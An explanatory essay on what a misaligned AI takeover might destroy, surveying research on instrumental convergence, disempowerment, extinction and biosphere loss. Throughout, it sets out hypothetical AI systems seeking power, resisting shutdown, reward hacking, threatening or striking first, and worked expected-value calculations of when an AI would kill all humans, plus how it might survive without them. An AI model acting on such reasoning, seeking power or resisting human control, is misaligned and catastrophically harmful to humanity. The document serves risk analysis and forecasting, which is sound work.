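# What a Misaligned AI Takeover Would Destroy: Part of Humanity, All Humans, or All Life

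## The possible outcomes of an AI takeover and how to tell them apart

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all the power that civilisation on Earth holds, by means other than trades with humans that they honour. The systems considered here are misaligned, meaning that their aims conflict seriously with what their developers intended. Most writing on the subject is about whether AI systems could gain that much power. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that what would then happen to humans has received less attention. The possibilities range from everyone living on under new rulers to the end of all life on Earth.

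No takeover has happened. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), although the article also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### Why an AI might seek power

Misalignment can arise because developers usually reward a system for a stand-in for what they want, and the system can earn that reward without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests once keys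 were plentiful.

A wrong goal becomes dangerous when it leads an AI to seek power. Almost any large aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no interruptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain. It arranges backup suppliers, keeps its own computing resources because dedicated machines respond faster, and resists shutdown in critical periods because downtime would stop the work. The AI could do all this without being hostile or valuing power for its own sake. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals find the same intermediate goals useful.

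Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea in terms of decision theory. Suppose an agent gives every final outcome a score, *u*, and always takes the course with the highest expected score. The value of reaching any point along the way is then the best expected score among the prospects still open from there. If option A leaves open every prospect that option B does, and more, the best expected score under A can't be lower than under B, whatever *u* is, and may well be higher. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore still has reason to predict that it will choose A. But real options often leave open different prospects, with neither set containing the other, and Tarsney proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute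 power, which is the case that matters for a takeover.

An AI would not necessarily pursue power to catastrophic lengths just because power is useful, as Thorstad argues. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Some misalignment would also be too minor to lead to a takeover, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A takeover requires an AI that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish that such AIs are likely. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence about how a powerful agent would act on its own, because it shows only what a model wrote when asked.

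Thorstad's objection concerns whether a takeover would happen at all. Asking what a takeover would destroy assumes that some AI put power ahead of human control. That AI might still place some value on human lives or on forests.

### From lost control to a dead planet

The mildest result is disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not anything kills them. AI systems could run the armies, power grids and factories while people go on living in their towns, adequately fed, with elections that no longer change anything. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans; incapacitation, in which humans can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which the species loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The people in those towns would be disenfranchised and probably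 dominated, but not incapacitated. Extinction would also disenfranchise humanity. Humanity could be disenfranchised without going extinct, but Bales thinks disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because the decisions would no longer rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

A partial catastrophe is a takeover, or a failed attempt at one, that harms or kills many people but not all. An AI might release a pandemic to break resistance, kill two billion people and rule the rest. Or it might release the same pandemic, lose its computers to a government raid a month later and never rule anyone. The death toll is the same in both cases, but only the first is a successful takeover, so the number of deaths alone doesn't show whether an AI took control.

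Human extinction means that every human dies. If most other life on Earth survives, the result is human-only extinction. Suppose an AI kills all humans to stop them from switching it off, then runs a modest set of mines, power stations and data centres while forest grows back over the suburbs. This would be a takeover by elimination, in which the AI gains secure power by killing all humans because it could not secure power with them alive. Its motive for killing humans does not automatically apply to forests, which cannot switch it off.

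Destruction of the biosphere is the loss of most or all life on Earth. The usual proposed cause is industrial expansion after a takeover. Rapid growth of the AI's factories, power supply and computing could ruin the planet even if the AI did not intend it. Humans would normally die too, but Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI with a very slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and still house people in a shelter.

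The outcomes run roughly in order of harm, but they are not successive stages, since either humans or the biosphere could outlive the other. Evidence for one outcome is also not evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses this point for extinction. An argument that AI could wreck civilisation still has to explain how the last people die, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances and some would adapt to almost anything.

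### What counts as death, and as extinction

Two people can agree on every physical detail of a scenario and disagree about whether humanity survived it. Suppose an AI scans every human brain, discards the bodies and runs the minds on computers. Redwood Research's notes count this as death only if the people did not consent and would still object on reflection. Greenblatt also counts as death a forced change that turns someone into an extremely different person, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Read literally, that definition would make humanity extinct even if everyone moved into computers voluntarily.

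Definitions of extinction also differ in their deadlines and population thresholds. Greenblatt's requires every human in the universe to die within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If an AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve for four centuries and then let them die, that would not meet his definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. A takeover that left 3,000 people alive in a sealed shelter would therefore count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under Greenblatt's. The tournament also asked about "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters who took part, generalists with good track records, put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of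 AI-caused extinction at 0.38%, so quoting the catastrophe figure as the extinction figure would overstate their estimate by a factor of more than five.

Many surveys don't separate the outcomes. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two respondents might both answer 10%, one thinking of everyone dying and the other of everyone living comfortably but without any say. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts the same wording for an audience at Harvard. Holden Karnofsky's essay on how AI could defeat humanity, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), uses "defeat" to cover people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The press usually uses the shorthand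 p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios found that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

Distinguishing these outcomes matters because some of the apparent disagreement about AI is about dates and which outcomes to count. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exercise that brought AI sceptics together with worried experts. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by more than a hundredfold. Their estimates were close on a wider question, which covered a thousand years and included major declines in population and very low well-being.

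### Two questions that sound like one

Whether AI will kill everyone is a different question from whether nature would survive if it did, but people regularly answer one when asked the other. Typically, one person claims that an AI that wiped out humans would also wipe out nature, and another replies that the AI would probably leave some humans alive. The reply may well be true, but it doesn't address the claim, which is only about cases where no humans are left.

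The second question asks for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Write E for human extinction and N for the survival of most other life. Then

P(N given E) = P(N and E) ÷ P(E).

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Imagine 100 takeovers that turn out as follows.

| | Most other life survives | Biosphere destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
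| Some humans survive | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| All humans die | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Nature survives in 72 of the 100 takeovers, but in only 2 of the 20 that kill every human, so P(N given E) is 10%. The chance of human-only extinction is smaller, 2 in 100, because it requires both that every human dies and that nature survives. Both people in the exchange could accept this table without retracting anything they said. The biosphere is destroyed in 90% of the takeovers that kill all humans (18 of 20), but all humans die in only about 64% of the takeovers that destroy the biosphere (18 of 28), because in the other 10 some people survive in shelters.

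Conditioning on extinction changes the answer this much because extinction is evidence about the AI. An AI that has killed everyone probably had no regard for humans, and perhaps none for other living things. But nature's chances also depend on why the humans died. Suppose there are only two possible reasons, that industry killed them as a side effect or that the AI killed them because they were a threat. Then P(N given E) is an average of nature's chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each reason is given that everyone is dead. In the first case, whatever killed the humans has probably killed most other living things as well. In the second, nature's survival depends on what the AI builds afterwards. Someone who thinks extinction would most likely come from an AI eliminating humans as a threat should therefore give nature better odds than someone who thinks industry is the most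 likely cause.

Many people say "extinction" while picturing a few thousand survivors in a reserve. An AI with a reason to keep those humans alive may well have a reason to keep a forest too, so these people's estimates of nature's chance of surviving are far too high for the case where no humans are left.

Greenblatt's estimates, unlike the tournament's, all assume that a takeover has happened. Comparing the two requires multiplying his estimate of the chance of extinction given a takeover by the chance of a takeover, then allowing for the different definitions and dates.

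### Where the disagreement starts

On one view, an AI indifferent to life would use everything it could, including living things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other end. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that living things hold energy an AI could use.

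Greenblatt holds the other view, that a takeover would probably leave survivors, though it might kill a great many people. He agrees with the first camp that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he doubts that the AI would entirely lack this motive, and he thinks a very small one could often be enough, because sparing humans would take so little of the AI's resources.

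Choosing between these views, or rejecting both, requires working through several questions in order, because each answer changes what the later questions are about.

1. Would the AI have to eliminate humans to take power or to keep it? If so, a slight wish to spare them is unlikely to save them.
2. Could it kill every human, and then survive without them? That would take self-sufficient AI: systems with machines, power and factories that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.
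3. Could the natural environment left behind threaten its power, and so give it a reason to clear that away as well?
4. What would its industry do to the living world, even with no intention of harming it?
5. What reasons might it have to spare humans or nature, and are they strong enough to cover the cost?
6. How probable is each outcome in the light of those answers, and on what condition?
7. What difference does the answer make to what anyone should do now?

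## Judging whether an AI would have to eliminate humans to take power

A misaligned AI could copy itself out of its developer's data centre and run on rented computers in a dozen countries while governments hunt for the copies. If it tried to take over while people were alive, they would probably find it and shut it down, or build another AI to fight it. But if it had designed a virus that could kill everyone, it could use the virus so that nobody was left to oppose it. Forests and oceans would threaten it far less than people do, so it would have no need to destroy them. It might even want to keep them, because many people value conservation, and an AI trained on human writing could pick up some version of that value while getting others badly wrong.

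This scenario, a takeover by elimination, is one of the better reasons to take human-only extinction seriously. An AI with enough regard for living things to spare the forests might still kill all humans, because sparing them would mean giving up its best chance of power, while sparing the forests might require little sacrifice. The usual objection, that such an AI would spare humans too, is a good one when sparing them would require almost no sacrifice.

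### What would have to be true

An AI would take power this way only if all of the following held:

- While humans are alive, the AI can't count on taking power and keeping it.
- Milder measures, such as watching people or destroying their technology, would not make it safe enough.
- It would do no better by waiting until it was stronger, or by making a deal.
- It can kill every human and then survive without them.
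- It wants power more than it wants humans to live.

Human-only extinction also requires that the killing, and whatever the AI builds afterwards, leave most other life intact. A virus that infects only humans would do less damage to other species than a nuclear war.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet together. An AI that can kill eight billion people and then run power stations and chip factories by itself is very capable, so it has less to fear from people. The scenario requires an AI that can kill everyone but can't control them. That is possible because killing can be easier than governing. A virus spreads by itself, whereas an AI that rules a hostile population has to keep watching it for as long as anyone might rebel. But this may be true only for a narrow range of capabilities.

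### Why living humans would be a threat

People could cut the power to an AI's computers or bomb them. They could also build another AI, which Nate Soares gives as a reason for the first AI to kill them in *But why would the AI kill us?* If people had just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, they could build a second. The second might stand a chance against the first even if humans alone did not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to make everything it built robust against whatever they came up with next, or to monitor the whole world for attempts to build a rival while people worked to get around the monitoring.

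*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the AI would have limited time to act, because other developers might finish a rival at any time. The rival could destroy it or force it to share the resources it wanted, so a young AI might have to act before it was ready. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the AI could instead become so dominant that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, though this may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes substantial resources. A group of AIs would have the same motive to prevent new rivals, because once they had agreed how to divide everything, they would not want to reopen the agreement for a newcomer.

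The deadline would be tighter if more developers were close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, assume that about 100 teams are trying to build a general AI and that all will succeed within the same two years, at evenly spaced times. A new AI would then appear roughly every week. They doubt that a week is long enough for the first AI to improve itself into an unbeatable position, and they suggest that causing a global catastrophe might be its most effective way to stop the other teams. With five teams instead of 100, the gap would be almost five months.

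This motive gives the AI a reason to remove people's ability to build AI, but not necessarily a reason to kill them all. Building a superintelligence takes chips, data centres and a lot of electricity. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that the AI could simply destroy this technology, because eight billion people living as cavemen would not produce a rival any time soon. This might kill billions, since most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive, but it would leave survivors. The AI would need a further reason to kill them too. It might fear that they would rebuild, or it might have no weapon that can target only some people, since a virus kills subsistence farmers as readily as chip engineers. An AI with only a few days to act is more likely to lack such a weapon than one with a few years.

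Another commenter doubted that humans could compete at all, because an existing superintelligence would be much better at building the next one. It would have more reason to worry about whether its own successors shared its goals. This argument is convincing if the AI is years ahead of anything people could build, but much less so if it has only a week's lead.

### Three levels of strength

What an AI would gain by killing people depends on how strong it is compared with them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein focuses on AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and that vastly stronger ones would no more need a strategy for dealing with humans than a person needs one for stepping on an anthill. AIs between those extremes would face hard choices about whether to fight, and only some of them would have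 to kill everyone to win.

An AI could be too weak either to hold power while people are alive or to kill them all. A takeover attempt would mostly expose it. It might still try, out of desperation or because it had misjudged its chances, and kill millions of people before the survivors stopped it from taking over.

**The AI in the scenario can win only by eliminating humans.** Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Soares that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI, which might struggle to ensure that living people posed no threat. Greenblatt similarly argues in Redwood Research's notes that a less powerful AI would probably kill a larger share of humanity, because it would have more trouble securing a very high chance of success any other way. The killing might also continue after a takeover if the AI still lacked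 full control, since the remaining people would pose a small threat.

Turchin and Denkenberger reach much the same view by considering what weapons such an AI would have. An AI only slightly above human level and still in hiding could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple bioweapon, or write malware that turned existing robots against people. An AI with more advanced technology, such as its own nanomachines, could probably take over without killing anyone.

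The claim is that, among AIs that take power, the weaker ones have more reason to kill people in the process. This does not make stronger AIs safer overall, because they are more likely to succeed in taking over, and their industry could kill everyone later.

An AI might be so dominant that humans would be no threat to it. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it. Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written about AI takeover, replied to Soares's point about monitoring in the same discussion by saying that a dominant AI could assign several superintelligent AI police to every human. He estimates that this would not take much energy compared with what the humans' own bodies use, and says the police could also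 run the humans' housing and infrastructure.

Rough arithmetic supports Shulman for an AI that has had time to build. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts. If the police used the same amount, they would need around 4% of the power civilisation uses today, and only about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. The AI could therefore supply enough energy for them quite early. Equipment would be harder to supply, because three police for every human means 24 billion police, plus the chips to run them and robots to act for them. An AI in its first months, hiding on rented computers, would have nothing like that. Soares could therefore be right about a new AI even if Shulman is right about an established one.

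The distinction matters because the AI might become established without fighting. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that cooperates with its owners saves the resources it would otherwise use for hiding and fighting. It could go on cooperating until it was a full superintelligence with a large infrastructure, and only then turn on them. By then it might no longer need to kill anyone. Waiting would be riskier for the AI if it expected a rival soon, or if its developers were likely to discover its aims and retrain it first.

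An AI could also dominate humans without dominating other AIs. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs at peace would gain almost nothing in the long run by growing a couple of days faster, but an AI at war that got a couple of days ahead of its enemy might end up with a much larger share of everything. It might therefore take the resources humans need to live, even if it could easily have protected them in peacetime.

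### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an AI cares only about ending up with secure power. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected score is its probability of success. It has two options.

It can try to hold power with humans alive, which works with probability 0.3. Or it can try to kill everyone, which works with probability 0.7. But once everyone is dead, nobody is left to repair its machines or run its power supply, and it manages to survive alone with probability 0.8. Its chance of secure power by elimination is

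0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

This is better than 0.3, so the AI would choose to kill everyone. Now suppose that it still depends heavily on human labour, and would survive alone with probability only 0.3. Then elimination gives

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21,

and the AI does better by leaving people alive. The two options are equal when its chance of surviving alone is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

| | Holds power with humans alive | Holds power by elimination | Better for the AI |
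|---|---|---|---|
| Can probably survive alone | 0.30 | 0.56 | Elimination |
| Probably can't survive alone | 0.30 | 0.21 | Humans alive |
| Dominant | 0.999999999 | At most 1 | Almost no difference |

Eliminating humans could raise the dominant AI's chance of success by at most one in a billion, even if elimination were certain to work. If it carried any risk of its own, such as damage to factories the AI still needed, it could easily leave the AI worse off.

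The example can also show how much the AI would have to care about people before it spared them. Let *h* be the value it places on humanity's survival, on the same scale where secure power is worth 1. If the AI leaves people alone, it gets 0.3 + *h*. If it tries to kill them, it gets 0.56 from power, and humanity still survives in the 30% of cases where the attempt fails, for a total of 0.56 + 0.3*h*. Sparing people is the better choice only if

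0.3 + *h* > 0.56 + 0.3*h*,

which means that *h* must be greater than about 0.37. An AI that valued humanity's survival at a hundredth of the value of power would kill everyone anyway. For the dominant AI, a value of slightly more than a billionth would be enough to spare them. The same small amount of kindness can therefore settle the matter for a dominant AI and be irrelevant for a threatened one.

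Real probabilities would be much harder to estimate than these. Goldstein notes that humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side would have past wars to learn from, and that an AI's strengths and weaknesses would differ greatly from a human army's. The AI could kill everyone because it wrongly concluded that it had to. It might also act without calculating at all. Some misbehaviour by current systems looks less like carrying out a plan than like slipping into a confused or openly malicious character, and a powerful AI in that state might kill people even when doing so made its own survival less likely.

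### Threats, allies and deals

An AI would usually have ways to take power other than eliminating humans, and many of them need living people. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2023), covers several. An AI could threaten mutual destruction with bioweapons, seize infrastructure through cyberattacks, build robot armies, and offer technology and other advantages to countries that worked with it. A country that accepted could supply factories, soldiers and legal protection. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that an AI would gain from killing fewer people, because it might need human allies for a transitional period.

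In the worked example, threats and allies raise the AI's chance of holding power while humans are alive. If they raised it from 0.3 to 0.6, killing everyone would no longer be the better plan, even for the AI that could probably survive alone.

But threats are also dangerous. An AI might have to carry out some of them to be believed, which is one reason Christiano expects a weak AI to kill many people. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a worse case, in which the AI builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to kill everyone unless humanity submits. If the AI valued victory highly enough, it could judge this plan worthwhile even if it expected a 99% chance of using the weapon.

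A deal might suit both sides better. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI with only a moderate chance of beating humanity is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less motive to fight, since cooperation becomes more attractive by comparison. The AI's choice depends on how it values cooperation against both successful and failed aggression. Suppose that a deal would give the AI in the example something worth 0.7 if humans kept their word, and nothing if they broke it. The deal would beat elimination, at 0.56, as long as the AI thought the chance of their keeping it was above 80%. An AI whose wants were easy to satisfy would accept a smaller offer. Shulman suggests that developers who can't make an AI robustly safe might at least try to give it such wants.

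*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* suggests why these trade-offs often get little attention. Much of the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways, and such an AI has little reason to bargain. An AI that would have to eliminate humans to take power has only one way to win, and perhaps not a very good one. Anyone who thinks this kind of takeover is likely has to explain why the AI would risk it instead of making a deal.

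Goldstein's explanation uses a standard model of war from political science, in which two sides fight over a stock of resources and the fighting destroys some of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original stock. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4, and many splits do. Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks their usual causes would be especially strong between humans and AI.

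An AI and humans might fight instead of agreeing on a split partly because they disagree about who would win. If each side thought its own chance was 80%, each would expect 0.64 of the total from fighting, and no split could give both that much. Such disagreement is likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. Many people might not bargain at all, because they could not imagine losing to something they regarded as a tool.

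Another cause is the shifting balance of power. Humans would expect the AI to grow stronger and demand better terms later, so they might attack while they still could. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a future shift of power. The AI might foresee a human attack and strike first. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI from then on, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it.

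Even if fighting began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies often rely on obvious shared limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. But an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a rule against attacking cities would protect only humans. Without shared limits, mass killing is more likely, although total war here means trying to disable the enemy completely, which need not involve killing everyone.

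If several AIs went rogue, failed takeover attempts could kill a great many people before any AI succeeded. Greenblatt notes that the more AIs go rogue, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. If there were 20 rogue AIs and each independently had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An AI that failed might leave humanity smaller and much more suspicious, and so harder for later AIs to surprise.

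### Whether many people could die without everyone dying

Threats, failed attacks and limited wars could all end with a large part of humanity dead and the rest alive. Arguably, though, such outcomes are unlikely, and a takeover would kill either very few people or almost everyone.

The main reason is that people would fight back. Suppose an AI took power peacefully and then let its industry make the planet steadily less habitable. People who saw what was coming would resist as hard as they could. If they could still hurt the AI, they might defeat it, or it might exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about humans to take power gently, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards. It would also have to consider the survivors harmless enough to leave alone.

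Societies under attack also tend to hold out for a time and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and medicine, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from an enemy that wants to massacre them, but only until it is defeated. People might catch a hostile AI early with few losses, but if their armies, power grids and factories failed first, little would prevent further killing.

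The range of capabilities that would let an AI kill half of humanity, but no more, may also be narrow. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill someone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts is survivable for some passengers and not for others. An AI whose power was growing fast might likewise go quickly from being unable to kill many people to being able to kill everyone many times over.

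This argument is stronger against the prediction that half of humanity would die than against the prediction that a few people would survive. Unlike passengers in a crashing airliner, people are scattered across the world, so the collapse of hospitals and armies might not reach the last of them. These survivors might also be unable to threaten the AI, which would remove its reason for exterminating them.

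Whether human resistance would give an AI reason to kill everyone also depends on how strong the AI is. An AI that could barely hold on to power would have such a reason if people fought it. A dominant AI with police for every human could stop a revolt without killing anyone, and even if it let billions die, the survivors' anger would not endanger it.

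## Judging whether it could kill every human and survive without them

An AI that stood to gain power by killing everyone could still fail in two ways. It might leave enough survivors for humanity to recover, or it might kill everyone and then break down because nobody was left to run the power stations. If the AI had long-term aims, killing everyone would make sense only if it expected to avoid both failures.

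### RAND's three scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND in 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, however many people died in it.

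Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. The nine nuclear-armed countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to make all the world's farmland radioactive. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The death toll would be enormous, but any survivors might rebuild.

Disease came closer to being able to kill everyone. The RAND researchers think a biological attack could probably be made to kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not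 rule it out.

The last scenario was deliberate climate change. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The authors called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, although they were unsure what part AI would play in it.

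Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to kill every human. It would need the goal of causing extinction, and control of relevant physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help it, to hide what it was doing, and to keep working without human support, because some people would still be alive after society collapsed and the AI would have to go after them. The AI would therefore have to be able to survive without humans to kill them all, since it could not continue if its data centres lost power when half of humanity was dead.

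The study does not rule out that AI could kill everyone. It identifies two ways that might work, but describes both as immensely difficult. It also concludes that extinction could not happen by accident, but this applies only to the three scenarios it examines. Those scenarios do not include industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the most likely cause of death under an AI with no motive to spare people.

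### Counting the survivors

Killing almost everyone is much easier than killing everyone, because a tiny fraction of 8.2 billion is still a lot of people.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82,000,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a disease with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to bring the population below 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

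The table gives the share of all humans who die, but a disease kills only people who catch it. Let *m* be the share of humanity that never catches it, and *L* the share of infected people who die. Then

survivors = 8.2 billion × [*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *L*)].

If *L* is 99.99% and one person in a thousand escapes infection, about 9 million people survive. Raising *L* to 100% only lowers this to 8.2 million. Beyond a certain lethality, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people escape infection.

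Humanity's chances depend on more than the number of survivors. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would be left with 100 people and no working hospital, and many of them would soon die. An island that kept the disease out would still have its families, nurses and fishing boats. According to RAND, an attacker might also combine several methods, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity might therefore die out even if enough people survived the attack to rebuild.

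All of this assumes that the AI has to act while humans can still oppose it. Critics of the study object that an AI already in control of the world would have an easier task, because it would have unlimited time. An AI might also be able to gain control without killing many people. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German raid on Rotterdam that killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the population.

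This is a good answer to anyone who cites RAND as evidence that a takeover could not end in extinction. It is weaker support for takeover by elimination, because an AI with centuries to spare already has secure power and would need some other reason to kill everyone, such as wanting the land they live on.

### Which methods would spare other species

A disease that infected only humans would leave most other species alive. Livestock would suffer without farmers, and some abandoned factories would leak, but most wild plants and animals would be better off without people clearing land.

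Extreme warming would be far worse for other species. Humans are unusually hard to kill with heat because they can cool buildings, grow food indoors and move thousands of miles. A climate that left humans nowhere to live would probably have killed most forests and large animals already. Microbes deep underground would survive, and perhaps some sea life, but the biosphere would be nearly destroyed.

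A nuclear war would greatly harm wildlife. But much of nature would probably recover if the war put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, since birds, mammals and many plants survived that impact.

An AI killing people to win a conflict would have practical reasons to choose disease over warming. Disease would act faster and leave factories and power lines standing, and the AI would not have to hide a huge chemical industry from inspectors for years. So the method that best suits a takeover by elimination also does the least harm to nature. Someone who imagines the AI ruining the climate to get rid of people will underestimate nature's chances of surviving the killing itself in this kind of takeover.

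### Why killing everyone might be suicide

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that in this case the AI would probably lose as well, because the people who keep it running would be dead. Its computers run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is held by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

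AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but argues that it could not be confident without trying. If the AI killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI making chips and running its own grid more easily than one lying about its goals.

The AI might instead force or persuade the right engineers to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the people it needed would be spread across the world.

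The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about the future would not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts notes that some humans kill others and then themselves, and does not dismiss the possibility that an AI would do the same.

A commenter complained that the argument overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. Some have easy partial solutions. If the AI could get by on a tenth of the world's AI chips, each chip lasted six years in use, and the spares kept well in storage, the stock could last for up to 60 years. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, since most grids would probably fail soon after their operators died. The AI might keep a few data centres running on solar panels and batteries, but it would still need a way to make physical repairs, such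 as replacing a burnt-out cable.

When it killed everyone, the AI would therefore need only enough power and robots to keep some of its computers running, not a complete industrial economy. It would then have to rebuild the rest of that economy before its spare parts ran out. This is far beyond any AI that depends on people for every repair, but it is easier than running the world's chip industry alone from the start.

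The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule living people without robots, or kill everyone and itself without them, but would need robots to rule a world without people. Governments would probably notice an ordinary robot industry being built and attack it before it was ready. In the essay's scenario, the AI avoids this by secretly taking power in one country through a human figurehead and building its robots there. The essay's guess is that this might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. That is very fast for an industry that would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and, according to the essay, hiding it could be difficult.

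### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. Such AI could keep copying itself after every human had died. She chose this milestone partly because it is easier to picture than "artificial general intelligence", and partly because it is directly linked to extinction. If misaligned AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too.

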